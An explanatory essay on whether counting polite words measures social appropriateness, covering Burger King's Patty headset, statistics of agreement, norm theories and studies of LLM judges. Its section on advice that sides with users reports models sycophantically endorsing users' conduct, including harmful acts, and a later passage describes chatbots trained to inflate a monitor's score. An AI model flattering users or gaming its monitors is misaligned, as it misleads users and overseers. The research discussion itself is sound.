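# Do surface cues measure social appropriateness in AI conversation?

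## Surface cues, judgments of conduct and automated monitors

Automated conversation monitors are programs that score what speakers do when they talk or write to one another, or flag conversations for a person to review. Many rely on surface cues, which are features of behavior that a person or a program can count or time with little interpretation, such as the words "thank you", a smile or a pause. Employers apply such counts to their staff, and developers can apply them just as easily to an AI system's transcripts. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have studied how well the counts agree with people's judgments of whether a speaker behaved well.

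In February 2026 Burger King's parent company, Restaurant Brands International, said it was testing a voice assistant named Patty in 500 US restaurants. Patty runs on OpenAI technology and talks to employees through their headsets. Durbin (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that Patty recites recipes, warns a manager when the drink machine runs low, and removes sold-out items from the digital menu on request. It can also detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that information with managers. The company told Restaurant Dive, a trade publication, by email that the system analyzes drive-thru audio for order accuracy and "coaching insights".

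Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, told The Verge that the company had asked franchisees and customers how to define and measure friendliness, according to HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*. Based on their answers, the company trained the system to detect particular phrases. A manager can ask Patty how the restaurant is doing on the resulting metric, which Inc.'s *Burger King's new AI assistant is designed to be helpful* calls "friendliness scores".

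Burger King says the tool is for coaching. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company told the Associated Press, and it called the word counts "one of many signals" managers can use to learn how service is going. eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* (2026) reports that managers see aggregated figures. A spokesperson's reply to critics, reported by CDO Magazine, is harder to reconcile with the word counts. It said the tool is "not designed to track or evaluate employees saying specific words or phrases". The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if the system counts words for each restaurant but not for each employee.

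Burger King planned to put Patty in every US restaurant by the end of 2026 and in many of its 380 Canadian restaurants around the same time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year* (2026). In late November, QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) still named Burger King among the chains using or testing technology that can track behavior such as friendliness and upselling.

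Patrick Doyle, the parent company's executive chairman, mentioned friendliness and the use of a polite word together when presenting Patty to investors: "Are they being friendly? Are they saying welcome?" There is a reasonable case for treating the count as close to a measure of friendliness. Most fast-food orders are short and alike, customers expect a greeting and thanks, and the occasional sarcastic "thank you" should make little difference to a total over thousands of orders. Asking customers also gives the choice of phrases a better basis than an engineer's guess would. But their answers show only which words people connect with friendliness. The company could test whether customers find the staff friendlier in restaurants with higher counts by comparing the counts with customers' ratings.

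EPIC's *Fast Company*, a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, quotes the group's counsel Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, who calls scoring workers on warmth or friendliness "sort of pseudoscience" and warns that the tools may penalize accents or disabilities. "Pseudoscience" is a fair word for a score that nobody has compared with anything, but not for one that has passed a proper test. The worry about accents applies even to a plain word count, because the software has to recognize a word before it can count it. If two employees each thank 50 customers, and the software misses one "thank you" in five from the first and one in 50 from the second, it will count 40 for the first and 49 for the second.

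Roux also said the company was "iterating" on ways to detect tone, according to Engadget's *Burger King will use AI to monitor employee 'friendliness'*. Tone would add to the set of cues, but the same question would remain open about the larger set.

### When the speaker is an AI system

Suppose a bank runs the same word count on its customer-service chatbot. A woman writes that her husband died on Sunday and asks how to close his account. The chatbot replies: "Welcome, and thank you for sharing that with us today! Please upload the death certificate whenever suits you. Thank you for banking with us, and have a wonderful week!" Most people would find this reply appalling, although it contains all three of Burger King's key words, one of them twice, and gives the woman a correct next step.

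In another conversation, a man tells a household-advice chatbot that he has mixed bleach with a descaler in a small bathroom and that his eyes are stinging, and asks whether to finish scrubbing first. The chatbot answers, "No. Get out of the room now, into fresh air, and call poison control." The reply contains none of the surface cues being counted, but a softer opening would have delayed the instruction he needed.

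Two invented exchanges show only that the number of surface cues can be a poor guide to conduct. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, and a monitor that fails on a few unusual conversations might work well enough on the others. But an average can hide the failures. If the bank's chatbot handles ten thousand balance inquiries for every conversation about a bereavement, a monitor could misjudge every bereavement conversation and still have excellent average accuracy.

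Delivery drivers face a real version of the bathroom case. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes an app from Drivosity that scores each trip from 0 to 100 on factors including acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. Corrin Kearney, who delivers for a Domino's in North Texas, said that drivers can lose points for braking suddenly to avoid a collision, and that managers at the store write up anyone who scores below 85. (Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to requests for comment.) Braking hard is the right thing to do in an emergency, even if it may well accompany careless driving on most trips. A score based on braking alone doesn't account for why the driver braked.

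In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) examine the cues that lead people to see an AI system as human-like, and sort them by strength. They class "I", "maybe" and "please" as low-level linguistic cues, distinct from more complex behavior such as justifying an action or managing the course of a conversation. They point out that words of either kind can suggest mental states that the model need not have. Human-likeness is different from appropriateness (a person could have written the bank's reply), but this point also affects what can be learned from counting polite phrases. A cashier who thanks the fortieth customer of the hour may be showing some attention, whereas a chatbot can thank every user without effort. If it does, the count hardly changes from one conversation to the next and cannot separate the good ones from the bad.

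Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that people respond differently to the same linguistic cues depending on their prior expectations, the setting and their cultural background.

### Judgments, criteria and proxies

A holistic judgment, which psychologists call a molar judgment, is a rating such as "respectful" or "appropriate" that combines many cues and their context. Someone who finds the bank's reply callous has considered the thanks, the exclamation mark and the news of a death together, and may be unable to say which of them decided the rating. Surface cues differ from holistic judgments by degree, in how much interpretation they require. Finding "thank you" in a transcript takes almost none, while deciding whether one speaker interrupted another or merely joined in takes some.

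The criterion is the judgment or outcome that a measure is supposed to predict. For Patty, it might be customers' ratings of friendliness, the number of complaints or the number of return visits, and a count could predict one of these but not the others. For a chatbot, possible criteria include the judgments of users, lay observers and experts, who may disagree about what is appropriate.

From here on, "monitor" means an automated system that scores or flags conversations. Monitors usually rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality of interest. The number of thank-yous is a proxy for friendliness. A customer's star rating is also a proxy for friendliness, since the customer may give five stars because the food came quickly. Using a human rating as the criterion therefore does not solve the measurement problem, although it usually brings the measure closer to the quality of interest.

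### How to read a correlation and a kappa

Studies of cues mostly report their results as correlations. A correlation coefficient, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. At 1 they rise together in perfect step, at −1 one falls in perfect step as the other rises, and at 0 there is no linear relation. The usual formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

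where x̄ and ȳ are the two means. Take five conversations with one, two, three, four and five polite phrases, which judges rate 3, 2, 5, 4 and 6 for friendliness on a seven-point scale. The mean count is 3 and the mean rating is 4. Multiplying each conversation's two distances from those means and adding the products gives 8. The squared distances add up to 10 for the counts and 10 for the ratings, so r = 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8, a very strong relation.

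If the conversation with five polite phrases were the bank's reply to the widow, and the judges rated it 1 rather than 6, the correlation would drop to −0.2. Changing one of the five conversations reverses the correlation's sign, which is a reason to distrust correlations from small samples and to ask what kinds of conversation a sample contains.

Correlations around 0.3 are easy to overrate. Suppose half of 200 conversations contain many polite phrases and half contain few, and judges call exactly half of the 200 friendly. A correlation of 0.3 then means that the judges call 65 of the 100 conversations with many polite phrases friendly, and 35 of the other 100. That is useful to researchers studying many conversations, but a manager who used polite phrases to pass or fail single conversations would be wrong about 35 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Researchers also square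 the coefficient to get the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, here 9 percent.

The judges need checking too. Inter-rater reliability is how far independent raters agree beyond chance, and the plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose that two raters label 100 chatbot conversations. Each calls 90 of them appropriate and 10 inappropriate, and they give the same label to 90. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would already agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, the common measure for two raters, subtracts that chance agreement:

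κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had called 50 conversations appropriate and 50 inappropriate, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90 matching labels would have given a kappa of 0.80. This difference matters for work on AI conduct because serious lapses may be rare, and two raters can agree on nearly everything while disagreeing about most of the lapses. In the first example, both raters marked the same 5 conversations as inappropriate, but only one rater marked each of 10 others. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that handles more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

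A measure can be reliable without being valid. Two people counting "thank you" in a transcript will agree almost perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show that the speaker was friendly. When the human ratings used to test a cue are unreliable, the correlation between the cue and the ratings shrinks toward zero. If a perfectly accurate count correlates at 0.6 with the judges' shared view, and any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.49, the standard correction for measurement error implies a correlation of 0.6 × √0.49 = 0.42 between the count and one judge's ratings. A weak correlation can therefore come from a poor cue or from too few raters.

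### Three separate claims

Arguments for and against cue counting often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that cues correlate with judgments, that a monitor built on cues measures appropriateness, and that the monitor stays accurate once people or systems try to score well on it.

To show that cues correlate with judgments, a researcher counts the cues in a sample of conversations, collects ratings from people who have not seen the counts, and compares the two. The result holds for conversations like those in the sample, but a third factor can produce it by affecting both counts and ratings. For example, when a restaurant is quiet, employees have time for a full greeting and customers get their food sooner, so counts and ratings could rise together even if nobody cared about the greeting.

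Because of that possibility, a correlation alone does not show that a monitor measures appropriateness. The score would have to change with the conduct itself across topics, speakers and settings, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the length of the queue or the employee's accent. Validity tests check this by comparing the score with other measures and by including cases where it is likely to be wrong, such as the bereaved customer and the man in the bathroom.

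Even a monitor that passed all those tests could become less accurate once its score became a target. Burger King says that it does not enforce scripts, but employees who know that the headset picks up "thank you" have a reason to say it more often, whatever their mood. They have a stronger reason in some fast-food systems where, according to QSR Web, individual scores can influence scheduling, discipline and job security. Chatbot developers can create the same pressure by training a model to raise the score or releasing whichever version scores highest. Data collected before this optimization cannot show whether the monitor stays accurate afterward. Suppose that training doubles a chatbot's polite phrases from two per conversation to four, but new raters who don't know about the change give it an average of 4.1 out of 7 both before and after. The score would then have been gamed, because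 the monitor would record a large improvement in conduct that the raters did not find.

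## What social appropriateness is and whose judgment defines it

Social appropriateness is how well an act fits the norms of the role, relationship and setting in which it occurs. A hug suits a sister at the airport but not a customer at a bank counter, even if the two hugs look identical. *Social appropriateness in HMI*, a paper on human-machine interaction, says the concept is hard to define because so many things determine it, and cautions that findings about people may not apply to machines.

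Several related qualities are easier to spot than appropriateness and often accompany it, so a company can measure one of them by mistake. Politeness is the use of courteous forms, and warmth is friendliness toward the other person. Empathy in conversation means acknowledging someone's feelings and experiences in a way that helps them feel understood. A helpful act advances what the person is trying to do, and a safe one avoids causing harm. None of these qualities is necessary or sufficient for appropriateness, as these invented cases illustrate.

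| Quality | Has the quality but is inappropriate | Lacks the quality but is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | A homework tutor asks a nine-year-old for her home address, with "please" and "thank you". | A climbing instructor shouts "Don't move!" at a pupil whose rope has come unclipped. |
| Warmth | A landlord's chatbot calls a tenant who is disputing a bill "sweetheart". | A court interpreter translates a witness's insult in a level voice. |
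| Empathy | A recruiter's chatbot picks up that an applicant's divorce still hurts and asks how she is coping. | A parking app confirms a payment and adds nothing. |
| Helpfulness | A pharmacy chatbot tells a caller which medicines his sister takes. | The same chatbot declines to tell him. |
| Safety | A fiction-writing assistant answers a request for a sad ending with a crisis-line number. | A cooking assistant gives a friendly recipe for home-canned beans that leaves a risk of botulism. |

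The bean recipe is socially appropriate, so even a perfect measure of appropriateness would not flag it. A developer who cares about poisoning has to test for it separately.

### How norms make an act appropriate

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) ask how people who disagree about values can live together. They answer that groups rely on a shared sense of what people should and should not do, which settles or prevents many conflicts without requiring people to agree on values.

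They define a norm using two simpler ideas, convention and sanction. A convention is a pattern of behavior that people repeat because others did it before them. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", although almost any other word would do. A sanction is an expression of approval or disapproval, such as a compliment or a scolding. A behavior is normative when approving of it, or disapproving of the alternative, is a convention across much of a society. On this definition, a norm can differ from what most people do. If most visitors to a park litter and most people still scold those who do, the norm is against littering. So a developer cannot find the norms for a chatbot just by counting what speakers usually say in a large collection of conversations, but also needs to know what people approve of.

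Some norms are explicit, such as laws and house rules. Others are implicit. For example, people cannot state exactly how close to stand to a conversation partner, but they recognize when someone stands too close. A researcher can put the explicit norms in a written checklist, but has to show people cases and collect their judgments to cover the implicit ones.

Norms of this kind govern conduct among strangers. Leibo and colleagues argue that between friends and relatives, appropriateness depends on the history of the particular relationship, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. An outsider who saw only one dinner might think that one friend was taking advantage of the other. Similarly, someone who reads a single transcript from a companion app that a person has used every day for a year may misjudge it because they haven't seen the earlier conversations.

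Leibo and colleagues want their theory to explain five regularities. Appropriateness depends on context, which includes the situation, people's identities and roles, and their culture. It is arbitrary in that a group could have settled on different standards. People usually act appropriately without thinking about it, standards can change quickly, and violations often bring disapproval. One of the paper's examples shows how much roles matter. A man may joke critically about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily that the father is "the worst" has probably overstepped, even though agreement is normally friendly.

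They also give a formal test of whether two expressions have similar meanings in a given context. Let p(· | c) be the probabilities that a person assigns to what comes next in context c, and let r(c) be the same context with expression v in place of expression u. The two expressions have similar meanings there if

KL[p(· | c) ‖ p(· | r(c))] < ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and ε is a small threshold. Suppose that a shop assistant says "cheers" instead of "thank you", which raises the chance that the customer takes offense from 1 percent to 2 percent. If offense or no offense are the only outcomes, the divergence is about 0.003. An undertaker who makes the same swap with a widow might raise the chance from 1 percent to 40 percent, for a divergence of about 0.46. With a threshold of 0.01, the two expressions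 are interchangeable in the shop but not at the funeral. A fixed word list has to treat them the same way in both places.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that AI developers will find no single standard of appropriateness that suits every product. They imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same language model, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. Either app could do the other's job, but a user who opens the comedy app has accepted different norms and has little ground to complain about a joke.

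The app only partly determines what is appropriate, because the situation can change during a conversation. A man may open the comedy app for help with a wedding speech and then write, in earnest, that he no longer wants to live. The theory can account for this change because it treats a person's state of mind as part of the situation, but a monitor that bases its standard on the app's name would still judge the reply as comedy.

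A deeper difficulty is that this kind of appropriateness depends on what people actually approve of, which may be unjust. Leibo and colleagues accept this, noting that people once considered practices associated with slavery appropriate and citing evidence that women more often receive and accept requests to do unrewarding work. A monitor that measured appropriateness accurately could therefore rate compliance with an unfair custom highly.

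### Distance, power and the size of a request

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the best-known account of how much politeness a situation calls for in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). They start from "face", the public self-image that every adult wants to keep. It has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens the first and requests threaten the second. They express the weight of a threat as a sum:

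W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in their culture. As W rises, speakers move from plain requests to friendly appeals, then to deference and apology, then to hints, and at the highest values they don't ask at all.

Suppose each quantity runs from 1 to 5. An office worker who asks the colleague at the next desk for a pen faces a weight of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If she asks the chief executive, whom she has hardly met, the weight might be 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow a pen?" would suit the chief executive, but the colleague would probably hear sarcasm or wonder what he had done wrong. A listener's approval can therefore rise with the number of polite markers, such as apologies and "possibly", up to the amount the situation calls for, and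 then fall. A straight-line correlation would understate or miss such a pattern. Software that scores politeness from the wording alone also receives none of the three quantities.

The formula models how D, P and R combine, but nobody can look up their values for a given conversation. The values are especially uncertain for an AI system. A chatbot that decides benefit claims has power over the user, whereas a user can delete a companion app at any time. Cultures may also disagree about what counts as an imposition. Yueguo Gu argued in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990) that an invitation does not ordinarily threaten the hearer's negative face in Chinese. On this view, a host who presses a guest to stay for dinner is being polite, although Brown and Levinson's account treats the pressure as an intrusion.

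*APRil* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of social awareness built from 2,196 Chinese scenarios, in which a good reply has to fit the relationship, the balance of power and the setting. In one example, an applicant has written to a professor and heard nothing for a long time. A language model may attribute the silence to a busy schedule and advise the applicant to keep writing, but the silence could be an indirect refusal. Even an exact measurement of how long the silence lasted would not distinguish between the two explanations.

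Lan and colleagues asked 12 models to analyze the scenarios and, as a separate task, to reply within them. Across models and settings, the average score was 68 out of 100 for analysis and 27 for replies. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because the reply task had nearly twice as many possible deductions per available point. But even before deductions, the models met 73 percent of the analysis criteria and only 50 percent of the reply criteria. A model that can explain a norm correctly may therefore still break it, so a developer who wants to know how a chatbot behaves has to look at its replies.

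### Experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges

Context determines what is appropriate, but someone still has to judge it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026, Nature Machine Intelligence) compared experts, crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and large language models (LLMs) as judges of 200 text conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and the other offers support. Empathy is only one of the concepts related to appropriateness, but choosing a judge poses the same difficulty for both.

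The judges answered 21 questions from four rating frameworks, each about one component of empathic communication. Three questions came from Empathetic Dialogues, three from EPITOME, nine from Perceived Empathy and six from Lend an Ear. Some concern visible acts, such as whether the supporter asked the other person to say more. Others require guessing at an inner state, such as whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. Three experts and three LLMs each gave 1,050 ratings, and the crowdworkers together gave 2,844.

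Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the disagreement. On a five-point scale, a gap of four points costs 16 times as much as a gap of one. The three LLMs agreed fairly well with one another, so most of the analysis uses only one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are some of the figures from Kumar and colleagues' 2025 preprint:

| What the judges rated | Expert with expert | Experts with LLM | Experts with crowd |
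|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Is appropriate and on topic | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Uses paraphrase to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
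| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The preprint reports the median agreement between the experts and the crowd as 0.33 in the results but 0.20 in the discussion. The 21 values in its table have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 looks like an error.

Kumar and colleagues compared the LLM with the median of the three experts' ratings (0.60) but compared the experts with each other in pairs (0.58). The median is steadier than any one expert's ratings, so the LLM's higher figure doesn't make it a better judge than an expert. The comparison suggests that the LLM came close to expert level on most questions. The LLM also tended to agree less with the experts on questions where the experts agreed less with each other. Across questions, expert–expert agreement had a correlation of 0.67 with expert–LLM agreement, but only 0.17 with expert–crowd agreement.

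Experts agreed most about components with clear verbal markers, such as questions and advice. They agreed less about what a supporter had understood or intended, which nobody can observe in a transcript. But the components that are easiest to rate are not necessarily the most important. A monitor most needs to catch lapses such as a reply that dismisses someone's grief, yet the LLM's agreement with the experts on whether replies were dismissive was only 0.17, its lowest on any question. On the only question that used the word "appropriate", the crowd came closer to the experts than the LLM did. That result calls for some caution because the question also covered whether replies were on topic and came from the framework on which experts agreed least.

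The 21 questions also overlap in what they measure. In the Perceived Empathy framework, raters separately rate how much a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of its nine questions, the experts' answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. Experts probably formed one overall impression of a reply and reported it several times. If so, a monitor that predicts the "validated" rating well has probably learned only that overall impression, not anything specific to validation.

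Crowdworkers rated more generously than experts, with higher averages on 18 of the 21 questions. Among the conversations that experts considered dismissive, 48 percent had at least one crowdworker who thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or demonstrated understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which experts considered dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everyone's. Four crowdworkers put the remark into four different categories, one of which was dismissive. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters reward good intentions. An hour of training did not make the crowdworkers on one dataset as reliable as experts, and neither did averaging several crowdworkers' ratings.

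Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that LLMs judge almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. That ranking treats the experts' ratings as correct. For the Perceived Empathy conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Measured against those ratings, the crowd judged better than the experts on six of the nine questions, and median agreement was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

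Kumar and colleagues suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both give high ratings out of courtesy. Weighted kappa can't rule this out, because it penalizes differences in level as well as in order. If an expert ranked the replies in the same order as the recipients but scored each one two points lower, kappa would fall while the correlation stayed at 1. Researchers could settle much of the question by reporting correlations alongside the kappas. There is also some evidence that lay people can tell good support from bad. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that participants reliably judged replies that met expert criteria to express more empathy. Lay raters may know which of two replies is better and still score both too high.

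### Advice that sides with the user

Users can also prefer replies that most outsiders would call bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied AI systems that flatter users or take their side too readily. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for general advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. An LLM judge classified the replies. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that explicitly affirmed the user's conduct, out of those that took an explicit position on it.

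On the general questions, human advisers endorsed the user's conduct 39 percent of the time. Their answers came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. The Science paper puts the models' average rate 48 percent higher, but its chart labels this as the difference from the 39 percent baseline, which suggests percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that individual models scored 38 to 55 percentage points above the baseline. If the average is also in percentage points, the models endorsed the user about 87 percent of the time, with individual models between 77 and 94 percent. The models also sided with 51 percent of the Reddit writers whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, ranging from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen. They endorsed 47 percent of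 the harmful acts.

Those percentages, including the 87 percent, count only replies with an explicit position. A typical model produced one for about 885 of the 3,027 general questions (roughly 30 percent) and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. Neutral replies may still do harm, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took them as approval.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. Flattery raised trust by 6 to 9 percent and willingness to use the system again by 13 percent in the two experiments for which the team charted these measures.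 Across all three experiments, flattery left people 25 to 62 percent more convinced they were in the right and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or make amends.

In one of the experiments, the researchers varied tone separately from content, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, but whether the reply took their side affected both. A monitor that counted friendly phrases would have measured tone and missed whether the reply took the person's side.

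Flattery can also be hard to detect because it may sound neutral. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and traced them to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It used no gushing words that a program could count. Participants rated the flattering and the critical systems as equally objective.

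How AI compares with people depends on which people are chosen as the baseline. In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the main findings but questioned the human baseline. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the objection that top-rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied, in a response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the system to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the dispute because people often see AI as a neutral source, and they got similar results when crowdworkers provided the baseline. It is still not known whether close friends would side with the user more or less often. The reply is consistent with Leibo and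 colleagues' theory, since a friend and an arbitrator may owe the same person different replies. It also means that judging whether an endorsement rate is too high requires first deciding which of those roles the chatbot has.

### The case for each standard

Experts have the strongest claim when a reply has consequences that the user cannot see. A pharmacist, for example, will notice when a kindly worded answer encourages a dangerous dose. Their authority on matters of tact is weaker because it depends on what they are experts in. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study applied definitions of empathy drawn largely from academic research, and they hardly agreed with the people the replies were for. More training would probably make experts agree more with one another, which would make their ratings more reliable but not necessarily more valid. Trained raters using a different empathy scheme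 have reached an alpha of 0.73, against a median of 0.55 for the experts in this study.

If norms among strangers consist of widespread approval and disapproval, as Leibo and colleagues argue, then asking a broad sample of ordinary people is the natural way to identify them. These raters also have no stake in the conversation. But they may read carelessly and rate generously, and they judge the transcript without knowing the relationship between the speakers. Better instructions may not help much, since Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines.

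Recipients know things that no observer can, such as whether a joke was welcome or whether they felt understood. Calling a reply supportive would be odd if the person it was meant to support felt worse for it. But the experiments on flattery show that recipients' immediate ratings can be badly wrong, at least by the standard of outsiders with no stake in the dispute. Recipients' ratings also omit the views of other people the advice affects. The girlfriend in the Stanford example had an interest in the advice but no chance to rate it. Developers could reduce the first problem by asking users again some weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out, but this would still leave out the girlfriend's view.

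A community's verdict, such as a forum vote or a written code of conduct, comes closest to the definition of appropriateness as fit with norms, and anyone can inspect and dispute it. But choosing the community is difficult. Cheng and colleagues warn that Reddit's verdicts may reflect the norms and biases of one population, and that their American participants may not represent other cultures. Forum voters also hear only one side of each quarrel. A majority can be unjust to a minority, and a monitor that follows the majority's vote will then repeat the injustice.

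These standards can agree. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes one study in which clinicians rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of physicians' answers. In another, 64 patients gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. The two studies used different questions and answers, but both clinicians and patients found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic. The choice of standard matters most when the response that pleases the recipient differs from the advice an informed outsider would give, as often happens in a quarrel.

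### Decisions that come before a validity test

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice about personal disputes, half of which side with the user. Users approve of 45 of the 50 replies that side with them and 25 of the 50 that don't. A panel of outsiders approves of 15 of the replies that side with the user and 40 of the others. Suppose also that a monitor passes every reply containing phrases of agreement, and that these are exactly the 50 that side with the user. Its verdicts match the users' 70 times and the panel's 25 times. The monitor is therefore fairly accurate if users define appropriateness and worse than chance if the panel does, and its designer can't use a statistical test to decide whose judgment to adopt.

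The designer has to make that choice, and it depends on the system's role. A bank's chatbot, a comedy assistant and a companion app are subject to different norms. The description of the role should include what happens when the situation changes mid-conversation, such as when a customer mentions a death. The designer also has to name the quality the score is meant to measure. A bank that only wants to know whether its chatbot is courteous can collect ratings of courtesy, provided nobody later presents the result as a measure of appropriateness.

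What the judges see can matter as much as who they are. They may reach different verdicts depending on whether they see an isolated reply, a full transcript, or a transcript with the customer's history. The wording and timing of the question may also change the verdict. A customer who liked an answer on Monday may have learned by Friday that it was wrong. Judges will also disagree, and an average can hide the disagreement. If nine people rate a reply 6 out of 7 and one rates it 1, the average is 5.5. That seems acceptable, but less so if the person who gave the 1 was the only one in the group whose husband had recently died.

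For conversations about a death, the bank might ask ten recently bereaved customers and three bereavement counselors to read each full transcript and rate, from 1 to 7, how well the chatbot's conduct suited a bank dealing with someone in that position. It could report the two groups separately and count a conversation as a failure if either group's median rating is below 4. Another bank might reasonably choose different judges or a different threshold, but once a bank writes down its choices, a researcher can check whether the number of thank-yous predicts the result.

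## How much a short sample of behavior reveals

Reading full transcripts, as the bank's panel would do, takes a long time, and watching video takes longer. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, mention a project in which two coders timed doctors' gaze throughout about 2,000 patient visits. The visits averaged about ten minutes, so measuring this one behavior required watching more than 300 hours of video.

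To save labor, researchers often use thin slices, which are short excerpts, usually under five minutes, from a longer stretch of behavior. In each slice, they may count the speaker's smiles, time how long the speaker looks at the other person, or ask people how warm the speaker seems.

Thin slices, or short samples of behavior, matter to anyone designing a monitor, partly because the human ratings used to check it may be based on excerpts. Some famous studies also appear to show that a few seconds of outward behavior reveal how well a person teaches or treats patients. Even if they do, a program might not be able to learn the same thing by counting outward behavior.

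The psychologists Murphy and Hall separate three questions about slices. Representativeness is whether a slice matches the rest of the conversation, so that someone who smiles more than others in one minute also smiles more than others over the full 15 minutes. Predictive validity is how well a slice predicts something other than the behavior in it, such as a patient's satisfaction. Accuracy-length validity is whether people judge a stranger's traits or feelings better after seeing more. A slice can be representative without having predictive validity, since how much someone frowns in one minute might perfectly represent how much they frown over an hour but predict nothing else.

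### A minute as a stand-in for the whole

In an early test that Murphy and Hall describe, 50 people had 15-minute conversations. One set of coders measured five behaviors in three randomly chosen one-minute slices, and another set coded the full 15 minutes. One minute was enough to show, with acceptable accuracy, who gestured, nodded, smiled and looked at their partner more than others. The coders needed two minutes for self-touching, such as rubbing one's face.

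Overall impressions can be stable too. In another study, raters judged the rapport between medical students and people playing patients from one minute each of the early, middle and late parts of a 15-minute interview. The ratings of the three slices correlated at 0.60 to 0.82. Some of that agreement may be carryover from one rating to the next, since raters may have scored the three minutes of an interview in a row (the study did not report whether they did).

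When slices agree only moderately, researchers can combine several. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability R of k slices together from the average correlation r between single slices:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.60, three one-minute slices give a reliability of 0.82 and six give 0.90. If r is only 0.10, reaching 0.90 would take 81 slices, and a 15-minute conversation contains only 15. For a behavior that varies that much from minute to minute, a researcher might as well code the whole conversation.

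A short slice of a conversation seems to reveal little about how much a person speaks in the rest of it. Across four studies of interactions lasting five to nine minutes, Murphy and Hall report no evidence that a person's speaking time in one slice reasonably predicted their speaking time in another. This is probably because one person tells a long story while the other listens, and then they swap. Slices of gaze, nods and smiles represented the whole interaction much better, especially when they came from the middle rather than the beginning or end.

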